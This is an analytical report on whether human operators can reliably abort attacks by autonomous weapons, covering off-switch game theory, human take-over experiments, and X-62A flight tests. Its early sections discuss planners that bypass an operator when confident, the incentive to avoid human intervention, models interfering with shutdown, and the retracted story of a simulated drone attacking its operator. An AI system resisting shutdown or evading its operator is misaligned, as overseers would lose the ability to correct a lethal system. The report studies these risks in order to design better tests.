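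| Estimated chance of a truck | Attack at once | Wait, perfect operator | Wait, 90% operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With the 90% operator, waiting has no advantage once the software is more than about 96% confident. This is true whether or not the confidence is justified, so an overconfident planner would bypass the operator in the cases where its mistakes most needed correcting.

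Waiting is unattractive because the operator stops some correct attacks. If 1% of attacks are mistaken and the operator catches 39% of them, as in the earlier example, bypassing the switch is better for the system than waiting once the operator stops more than about 1.2% of correct attacks.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also accept that some people should not be able to switch the robot off, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

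### Objections to the game

The simplest version assumes a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the person err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot may have. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when human rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty does not guarantee that it will, as the 95% and 99% rows of the table illustrate.

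A more damaging objection is that the person may lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant that deletes files with code suited to either an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system is running, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. Matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system does little harm (−1), but running new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). If all four combinations are equally likely, an assistant that always asks averages at most 1. An assistant that asks only about new code, and runs old code without asking, averages 1.75, so even a perfectly rational user does better here if the assistant sometimes acts without giving them a chance to switch it off.

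Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less, and so can limiting the messages between them. If either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. A munition's operator, who has only a few seconds to look at compressed video, is far from that condition.

The game also has no penalty for waiting. In the 95% row, waiting for a perfect operator gains 0.15, so a penalty larger than that, perhaps because the truck might reach cover, would remove the reason to wait.

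All these models describe idealised agents that calculate expected values. A learned planner may contain no estimate of what its operator wants, so the game is more useful for guiding designers than for predicting how a planner will behave. A manufacturer can freeze the planner before delivery so that overrides in service cannot change it. But the frozen planner keeps whatever it learned from overrides in training, and the records of operators' actions that the HALO Act would require are an obvious source of training data for the next version.

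### When a possible override counts as a cost

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the possibility of human intervention lowers the expected value of almost any goal that needs continued operation. If a mission is worth 1 without intervention, and there is a 10% chance of an intervention that would reduce that value by 0.8, its expected value is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Halving the chance raises the expected value to 0.96, whatever the mission is.

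Clark's argument holds only under several conditions. The agent must treat its goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected, either to learn more about the goal or to catch its own errors. The goal must not require human welfare, and other factors, such as the resources people supply, must stay the same. The uncertain robot in the off-switch game does not meet the condition about correction, because it benefits from being corrected. The argument also does not apply to a Q-learning robot that ignores interruptions when learning, because its estimates do not include any loss from them.

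As Clark acknowledges, the conclusion follows almost by definition from these conditions. It concerns an agent's incentive, not what the agent will do. For example, suppose an attempt to halve the chance of intervention reduces the mission's value by 0.01, works half the time, and has a 10% chance of provoking a shutdown that loses the whole mission. The attempt gains 0.02 on average, but the risk of shutdown loses about 0.10, so the agent does better to comply. It is unknown how many real systems meet the conditions.

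In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to broader arguments of this kind on the grounds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that avoiding shutdown could hinder those goals. Tests have found some current AI models interfering with shutdown, but Thorstad considers the evidence too narrow to support predictions of catastrophe.

### The simulated drone that never existed

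In 2023 many news outlets reported that an American military drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation. The source was a talk at a London conference by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton described a drone trained to destroy missile sites, with an operator giving the final "go/no go". In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator who was refusing permission. After training penalised attacking the operator, it attacked the communications tower instead.

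No such simulation took place. The Air Force denied running one, and the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had published the remarks, added a correction on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, but he still called the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

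The story does illustrate a scoring problem. If the drone is penalized only for attacking the operator, it can still earn points by destroying the communications tower. The story also depends on whether the drone needs approval for each attack, a design choice that most retellings missed. If it does, destroying the tower gains it nothing, because it cannot fire without a "go". Cutting the link helps only if the drone treats silence as approval, or if the planner can fire without permission. A release gate outside the planner would prevent it from firing without permission. A planner that learns by trial and error could discover this strategy only in a simulator that let it attack the tower and still awarded points for later hits.

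In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) argues that such behaviour, had it occurred, would have been a reason to fix the drone rather than abandon the project, since developers run tests to find such faults. That is reasonable for faults that show up in tests, but the policies trained by evolution strategies behaved well in the one place where the supervisor checked.

### Override tests after further training

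Suppose inspectors test the munition while its planner uses slow approaches, and operators stop 61% of mistaken attacks. The manufacturer then trains the planner further with the score that rewards any hit, and the planner switches to fast approaches. The button, the radio and the crew are the same, but operators now stop only 2% of mistaken attacks. The original result was correct for the earlier planner but does not apply to the retrained one.

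A proof of safe interruptibility would not make the old result valid again, because it describes the outcome of unlimited training, and a manufacturer stops much earlier. In Langlois and Everitt's off-switch world, some runs of repaired Sarsa were still switching between strategies late in their 100 million steps of training. Two copies saved at different points in such a run could therefore respond differently to the same off switch.

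A test report should identify the exact version of the planner. If the manufacturer trains it further, inspectors need to know which training method it used, how the software recorded overrides, and how many points an aborted attack earned. Inspectors can use these details to spot that the override may have become less effective, but they need a new trial to measure by how much.

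## Experiments on how fast and how well people override machines

In the worked example of the circling munition, the operator typically responds in 4.4 seconds and recognises 70% of mistaken attacks. Experiments can replace these invented values with measured ones, though most participants have been drivers in simulators, students or members of the public, and none was supervising a real weapon.

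### How quickly drivers take back control

The largest body of evidence comes from studies of cars. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, often with a film or a phone to keep them busy. An alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and researchers time how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

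The standard deviation in the meta-analysis, 1.45 seconds, is easy to misread. It measures how much the averages of 520 test conditions differ from one another. For an override, the differences between individual responses matter more, because one slow response is enough to let a mistaken attack through. An indirect estimate of these is possible. In 14 studies that gave both figures, the mean was about 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow the lognormal curve used earlier, with spread s, then

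mean ÷ median = exp(s² ÷ 2) = 1.123, so s = 0.48

This spread of 0.48 is wider than the 0.4 in the worked example and much wider than the 0.28 from nuclear control rooms. At that spread, the munition's operator, given six seconds of warning, would act in time in 60% of attacks instead of 63%. The operator would need 10.7 seconds of warning, instead of 9.5, to act in time in 95% of attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows what speeds people up or slows them down.

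| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time, not the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Hearing an alert instead of only seeing one | 1.41 s faster |

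The last two rows are each based on five or fewer studies. Even so, the sound alert is a cheap improvement to consider for the munition, which currently signals only with a silent box on a screen.

Because operators get faster with practice, repeated trials can overstate how often they would act in time in service. A trial in which each operator stops twenty attacks would mostly measure practised responses, but in service the first response may be the one that matters. If an operator's first real override took 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, the chance of acting in time would fall from 63% to 42%.

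People also take longer to respond when they have more time available. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average take-over times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. The earlier table of warning times assumed that the operator responds at the same speed however long the warning is, so it probably underestimates how many people would press the button within a three-second warning. It probably also overestimates how much they would understand by then. Some of the driving studies found that people with little time responded fast but dangerously, with violent braking or steering.

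The method makes drivers look better than they were in two ways. Take-over time ends at the driver's first input, even if that input was wrong. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, because they had no take-over time to record.

### Understanding the scene takes longer than pressing a control

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured people's understanding of traffic separately from their reaction speed by giving them no controls. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as faster than, slower than or the same speed as their own.

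Participants needed different amounts of time to take in different kinds of information. Their accuracy at placing cars in the correct lane improved up to about 3 seconds, their counts of the cars up to around 7, and their estimates of distance up to around 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation drew on research of this kind when it proposed a five-second minimum, but whether five seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to know.

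Participants judged their own understanding poorly. Those who felt that a clip was too short did not do significantly worse than the others. Operators' statements in a debriefing that they had plenty of time are therefore weak evidence that they did.

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) added a decision in a follow-up study, *Take over!*. They showed 32 people similar clips, some with a car stopped directly ahead, and then gave them five seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, only braking, and leaving the automation alone. The paper's counts, added up over all clip lengths, distinguish several kinds of failure.

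| Response | Stopped car ahead (512 trials) | No hazard (384 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 388 (76%) | 348 (91%) |
| Intervened, but with the wrong manoeuvre | 92 (18%) | – |
| Intervened needlessly | – | 29 (8%) |
| Chose not to intervene | 18 (4%) | – |
| Gave no answer in time | 14 (3%) | 7 (2%) |

Participants rarely missed the hazard. Most of their errors were in choosing how to respond, and in 76 of the 92 wrong manoeuvres they erred on the side of caution by braking when a free lane was available. The operator of a munition with a single abort button would not face that choice, but might have to recognise an ambulance half hidden by trees, which is far harder than recognising a stationary car that fills the windscreen. A study by Samuel and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues cite in their 2017 paper, used a hidden pedestrian hazard. Drivers returning from automation needed at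 least eight seconds to detect it as reliably as drivers who had been in control throughout.

The one-second clips show that a threat can narrow attention. When a clip included a stopped car, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror by the end, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. A bright box around one vehicle might similarly draw an operator's eye away from an ambulance pulling up beside it, though the participants in this experiment did not watch aerial video.

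Among participants who correctly steered right, 31% failed to place a car in the left lane in a memory test afterwards, although a car there was the reason not to steer left. They may have noticed the car and forgotten it, or they may have guessed correctly. Either way, testers should measure decisions directly, because memory test results are only loosely related to them.

### Machine advice about whom to attack

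An operator with enough time may still accept the machine's mistake. The best evidence on people close to military service comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

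In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the study did not test whether training caused the difference.

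Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is probably much too high, because it counts anyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the cadets' total of 516 almost exactly matches the number of easier trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% = 519). Many of the supposed rejections may therefore be trials in which the cadet's first answer was already correct.

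The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that reliance on AI advice rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more compliant before further training makes them less so. However, only some of this reliance is automation bias, because the figures include switches from wrong answers to right ones.

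Participants deferred far more when they had no way to check the machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments. The researchers first reminded participants that errors could kill children, then showed them eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

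| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most participants deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them, even though its advice was worthless and it had introduced itself as fallible. They were somewhat less likely to defer if they had first identified civilians.

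The participants were not necessarily foolish to defer to the robot. On average they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether those answers were right. Those who deferred had started out less confident (49 in the first experiment) than those who kept their answers (66). If someone only half remembers a picture and believes the robot is competent, deferring to it is reasonable. The experiments are therefore good evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine on a lethal decision, but they provide little support for the claim that people would ignore an ambulance they could plainly see.

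The studies' percentages are not directly comparable, but much of the gap between them probably arises because participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, while participants in the drone task had only a fading memory of it. For the munition, keeping a sharp picture on the screen may protect people better than a warning to be sceptical.

### Why a test must count needless overrides

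A test needs to count both missed and needless overrides, because otherwise an operator could score well by stopping every attack or by never touching the control. Distrusting a machine can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from their own combat system.

Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general willingness to act with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

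d′ = z(share of mistaken attacks stopped) − z(share of correct attacks stopped)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher d′ means the operator distinguishes good attacks from bad ones more reliably. The next table uses invented results for three versions of the munition's display.

| Display | Mistaken attacks stopped | Correct attacks stopped | d′ |
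|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Box with a confidence score | 50% | 4% | 1.8 |
| Box with a sharper picture | 85% | 10% | 2.3 |

The sharper picture is a real improvement, but the confidence score leaves d′ unchanged, so operators are no better at spotting mistakes and have only become more willing to let attacks proceed. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the score cut needless aborts by more than half.

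The balance also depends on how often the planner errs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks are mistaken. With the plain box, the operator stops 7 of those 10, but also 99 of the 990 correct attacks, so about 14 of every 15 aborts are needless. A commander who sees only the lost munitions may press the operator to abort less often.

### Do explanations and displays help?

Labels can change how much people trust an adviser without helping them find its errors. In both aircraft experiments, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, but these labels were unrelated to whether a given piece of advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn found that the "extensively tested" label made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers with that label. Kahn and colleagues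 treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is fair if testing makes advice more accurate outside the experiment.

How the machine communicated had a smaller effect. In Holbrook and colleagues' second drone experiment, participants changed their identification in 68.9% of disagreements with a machine that talked with them, and in 65.1% with one that only displayed its advice as text. Both machines gave the same random advice.

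Explaining a machine's reasoning can also encourage misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found this effect with both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations, particularly among people who know little about AI. The measures that worked best made people check the output independently. For the munition, this might mean showing the operator the vehicle before revealing the planner's label for it. That would use up some of the warning time, so it would suit a slow search better than a fast dive.

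The evidence on displays of what a machine is doing, or is about to do, is more encouraging but thin. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, cited in the 2020 paper by Lu and colleagues, drivers saw a strip of lights that indicated the state of the automation and possible hazards. They looked at the road more, and when they took over they were more likely to steer and less likely to brake hard. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, alerts that pointed towards the hazard had almost no effect on take-over time, though they may have improved what drivers did next. A display of the planner's intended path could similarly help an operator by showing where to look before the box appears, but it would count as an aid to override only if it raised d′ in a trial.

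### Rare faults and several munitions

Faults were common in all these experiments. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft task, the robot disagreed in half of the drone trials, and 16 of the 28 clips in the 2020 driving study contained a hazard. By contrast, an operator of a reliable munition might see one mistaken attack in a hundred, or far fewer, after hours without a fault.

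People are probably worse at overriding a planner that hardly ever fails, because they have little reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

A better planner can make a weapon safer even if the operator stops a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose a planner is mistaken in 10% of attacks and its operator stops 70% of those mistakes, so 3 attacks in 100 go wrong. A retrained planner is mistaken in only 1% of attacks, but the operator, who now expects it to be right, stops only 20% of the mistakes. Then 0.8 attacks in 100 go wrong. A low accident rate therefore does not prove that people are catching the errors, and a manufacturer should not claim both safety and effective override on the same evidence.

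Because mistaken attacks are rare, trials also have to be large. If operators catch about 70% of mistaken attacks, testers need roughly 320 of them to measure that rate to within five percentage points. If one attack in a hundred is mistaken, the trial must include about 32,000 attacks. Planting extra mistakes shortens the trial, but operators soon learn to expect them. A better design would give about 160 operators one long, routine session each, with only two planted mistakes per session.

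None of these experiments had one person supervising several machines, so they cannot test the earlier calculations for ten or twenty munitions. The driving studies give a rough idea of how much a competing task delays a response. If a hands-free visual task slowed the munition's operator by 0.29 seconds, as it slowed drivers, the chance of acting in time would fall from 63% to 56%. If the delay were 1.33 seconds, as it was for drivers holding a device, the chance would fall to 37%. Part of that larger delay comes from moving the hands, which an operator already at the console might avoid.

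Switching from one munition's video to another's may delay an override even more, because the operator has to make sense of a new scene. Participants in the 2017 motorway study needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out how many cars there were and where. A view from above with one marked vehicle should be simpler, but a six-second warning leaves little time for delay. A trial should therefore report missed and needless overrides separately for each number of munitions an operator supervises.

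In *Meaningful Human Command*, S. Kate Devitt suggests preparing crews by changing the speed of events in simulation, but offers no experimental results. Fast engagements would run slowly enough for people to follow each decision, and long, quiet missions would run quickly enough to hold their attention. But speeding up quiet missions would remove the waiting, so crews would practise recognising a fault but not the hours of vigilance that come before it.

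### From volunteers to crews

The experiments differ from combat in ways that push the results in opposite directions.

| Difference from a crew in combat | Probable effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Participants expect faults and meet them often | Makes overriding look easier than it is |
| Sessions are short and participants rested | Makes overriding look easier |
| In driving studies, the hazard is usually obvious | Makes recognition look easier |
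| In the advice studies, people decide before they hear from the machine | Probably makes them look more independent |
| Most participants have little training | Makes overriding look harder |
| Drivers must reposition their hands and choose a manoeuvre | Makes responses look slower than pressing one button |
| Nobody is in real danger | Unclear |

Danger could help or hinder human override. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers in a simulator may feel less pressure to respond quickly, which would make real responses faster. But fear and fatigue can narrow attention, and a crew under fire may be more inclined to let the weapon shoot.

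Because nobody knows how far these effects cancel out, a manufacturer should not copy the cadets' 8% or the robot experiment's 62% into a calculation for a particular weapon. Comparisons between conditions are likely to carry over better than absolute figures. Zhang and colleagues argue this about simulators, which may show the right direction of an effect even if the number of seconds is wrong. A designer can reasonably add a sound to the box based on the driving studies, but would still have to time the crews who will use the weapon.

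## Tests of learned systems on ranges and in flight

Much of the public evidence from real flights comes from one aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it with pilots aboard.

### Dogfights without a takeover

In December 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying the X-62A with AI agents (programs that control the aircraft). EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied software, and a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong, according to DARPA (2023). In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16.

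The two pilots in the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents to compare them. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over the flying, and gives a total of 21 test flights up to September 2023. According to a statement from Edwards Air Force Base, where the dogfights took place, the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but did not need their safety switch during the dogfights. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft in May 2024 while agents responded to a simulated threat, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

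The agents performed well in these tests, but the results don't show how often an override would succeed. An override is tested only when someone has to stop the software, and according to these accounts, no one had to.

A safety pilot could have had very little time to take over. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of the other F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, while drivers in the simulator studies took 2.7 seconds on average to take over a car. Safety pilots are better trained and more alert than those drivers, but they would still have to act on early signs of trouble.

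The aircraft also has automatic safety trips, which switch off the experimental software when a limit is exceeded. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits these trips with letting the team update its agents and fly them again within hours. An automatic trip is not a pilot's decision to intervene, so a test with no recorded takeovers could still have had many trips, and a full test report would count both.

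The flights were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that X-62A testing does not include real-world sensors, enemy interference, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air combat.

### How a pilot's override reaches the controls

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly either the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The method is to diagram every command and feedback signal in the system, then ask how each could cause harm. Harm can come from giving a command in the wrong situation, failing to give it, giving it too early or too late, or continuing it for too long or too short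 a time.

The design has three layers of protection.

| Layer | What it monitors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance filter | Distance to the lead aircraft and the edge of the permitted airspace | Adjusts the network's commands |
| Envelope monitor | Flight limits such as speed, angle of attack and load on the airframe | Disconnects the network and hands control to the safety pilot |
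| Safety pilot | The whole situation, including hazards the software ignores | Takes control |

The pilot's stick commands go straight to a selector, which determines whose commands reach the aircraft, but the pilot's request to switch control goes through the envelope monitor. In this design, a fault in the monitor could block both the pilot's override and the automatic trips. The real X-62A may be wired differently, and the Air Force's statement that pilots can disengage the AI independently does not settle whether they can do so without the monitor. Testers could check this on the ground by freezing the monitor and then trying to take control. They could run a similar test on the circling munition, whose stop command might pass through the computer that runs the planner.

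The test conductor on the ground, the lead pilot and the safety pilot can each stop the test. The safety pilot has the final say and should be able to see the lead aircraft at all times. The conductor watches data from the aircraft and speaks to the pilots by radio, so a stop called from the ground involves more steps and takes longer.

Hobbs and colleagues also propose training the network to fly in ways that help the pilot supervise it. Within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, the network should stay at or below the lead's altitude so that the safety pilot can keep it in view. The filter does not enforce this rule, and the pilot has to judge whether a breach is serious enough to require intervention. Training could similarly reward a munition's planner for approaches that give the operator a clear view of the target.

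The limits of the X-62A's envelope monitor lie well inside what the aircraft can withstand, so the pilot has room to recover after a trip. A munition has no pilot aboard, so a trip must be followed by a safe automatic manoeuvre. Successful trips in the X-62A do not show that such a manoeuvre would work.

### When software overrides the pilot

A later series of X-62A flights tested an automatic safeguard and put a human pilot in the position of the untrusted controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 test points, or planned test scenarios, which they flew in five flights in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, is a form of run-time assurance that blends two commands:

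command sent to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

The pilot tried to break the limits. Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test, and on one side of a geofence, a virtual boundary, in others. It succeeded each time. For about 25 seconds of one geofence test, λ was close to 1 and the pilot's attempts to roll towards the boundary had almost no effect.

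Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, although the load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in some tests. They attribute the overshoots to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The overshoots show why testers should define success before the first flight. For the munition, testers would need tracking data to confirm that each abort took effect before the commit point.

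The flights also show that an automatic safeguard can conflict with human authority. Suppose a munition's operator sees a crowd ahead and steers left, which would take the munition across a geofence. Software like Guardrails would hold it at the boundary and might keep it heading for the crowd, because none of the software's limits concern crowds. The X-62A's pilot could disengage Guardrails, and did so to end one test. The designers also chose to leave the pilot some influence near the altitude limits, even though this made the aircraft bob up and down when the pilot pushed against the lower limit.

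A weapon's designers would have to decide which command takes priority in each pair that could conflict. An abort might override a geofence, for example, but not the limit that keeps the munition from hitting the ground. Testers would then need trials in which the two commands conflict.

Singletary and colleagues did not fly Guardrails with a learned agent in control. Molnar and colleagues combined a different safety filter with a neural-network controller on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

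### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters. *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in July that one had fired a real AMRAAM air-to-air missile in a test. In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A drone in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). By December, four of the drones were taking part in their largest evaluations so far (Aviation Week, *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*).

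None of these milestones measures an abort, and the Air Force does not appear to have published an abort rate for the drones. The October flight shows that a pilot in another aircraft can direct the drone, but not how often that pilot, while also flying a fighter, would notice that the drone had chosen the wrong target and stop it in time. The missile test also raises the question of when the commit point occurs. If nobody can recall the missile, the commit point is the moment of launch, and regaining control of the drone after that would not stop the missile.

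Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range and that DARPA's next step is combat beyond visual range. Supervision will be harder at those distances because a pilot cannot check a target by eye and has to rely on sensors, which may be the same ones that misled the drone.

### What a run of successes proves

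Suppose testers stage a number of mistaken attacks and the operator stops every one. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.95, testers need enough trials that a weapon below that standard would pass less than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 59

Stricter claims need far more trials, and a single failure adds more than half as many again.

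| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% success | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% success | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% success | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The Guardrails test points were not independent samples of some wider set of conditions, because the researchers planned them in order of increasing difficulty. If they had been, 14 successes out of 14 would show, by the same formula, a success rate of at least 81%. Likewise, 21 flights without a takeover would show that at least 87% of similar flights need none, but that figure describes the agents' performance and does not measure the override.

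Tests that allow no failures suit components that should almost never fail, such as the stop button or a release gate, but they are a poor way to measure people. In the earlier worked example, operators stopped 39% of mistaken attacks. An operator with that rate has a 94% chance of missing at least one of the first three mistaken attacks. Testers learn more by estimating how often operators stop mistaken attacks, with a margin of error.

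The trials also have to be independent, but a crew that handles one mistaken attack well will probably handle the next one well too. While 300 independent trials would be enough for the 99% claim, 300 trials made up of ten crews facing 30 attacks each may not be. If the correlation between results from the same crew is 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 77 independent trials, enough for the 95% claim but far short of the 99% claim.

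Repeating a scene has a similar drawback. With a frozen planner, testers who repeat one approach 59 times learn something about the operator but very little about the planner.

### Conditions the trials left out

A success rate applies only to the mix of conditions that the trials sampled. Suppose operators stop 99% of mistaken attacks on open ground, where all the trials took place, but only 10% of those near trees, where vehicles come into view late. If a quarter of mistaken attacks in service happen near trees, the overall rate is 0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 77%. More trials on open ground would narrow the margin of error around 99% but would not reveal the lower rate near trees.

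Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. It recommends choosing test points that cover the range of conditions instead of repeating a few points.

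Earlier results also become weaker evidence when the system changes. If a manufacturer retrains the planner after 200 of 299 successful trials, only the last 99 test the new version, and they support a claim of 97% instead of 99%. In the X-62A programme, engineers retrained the AI daily and made more than 100,000 lines of software changes, according to Flying. This was a sensible way to improve the agents quickly, but it means the 21 flights did not all test the same version.

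Some systems keep learning in service, and so change without an update. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then starts to avoid all brown surfaces. It warns that test results for such a system describe it only at the time of the test, and that the system may gradually lose what it learned in training about rare but important situations.

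A system with memory raises the same problem even if its model is frozen. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own earlier inferences along with observations, and the incoming officer cannot tell them apart. No software has changed, so nobody orders a new test. Erasing the memory would restore the tested version, but would also make the assistant much less useful.

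### A harder test

A better trial of the munition would begin in a simulator, where testers would search for the approaches that give the shortest warning. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends automated searches for the boundaries where a system's behaviour changes sharply. Testers could run the planner through 100,000 simulated attacks, rank them by warning time, and stage many of the worst ones with people.

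Because this method selects difficult cases, testers have to weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose one mistaken attack in ten gives less than three seconds of warning, but testers draw half of their trials from this group. Operators stop 5% of the short-warning attacks and 70% of the others. The plain average, 37.5%, understates how often operators would stop a mistaken attack. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 70%, or 63.5%. The test report should give both the 63.5% and the 5%, because a commander may be able to avoid the places where short warnings occur.

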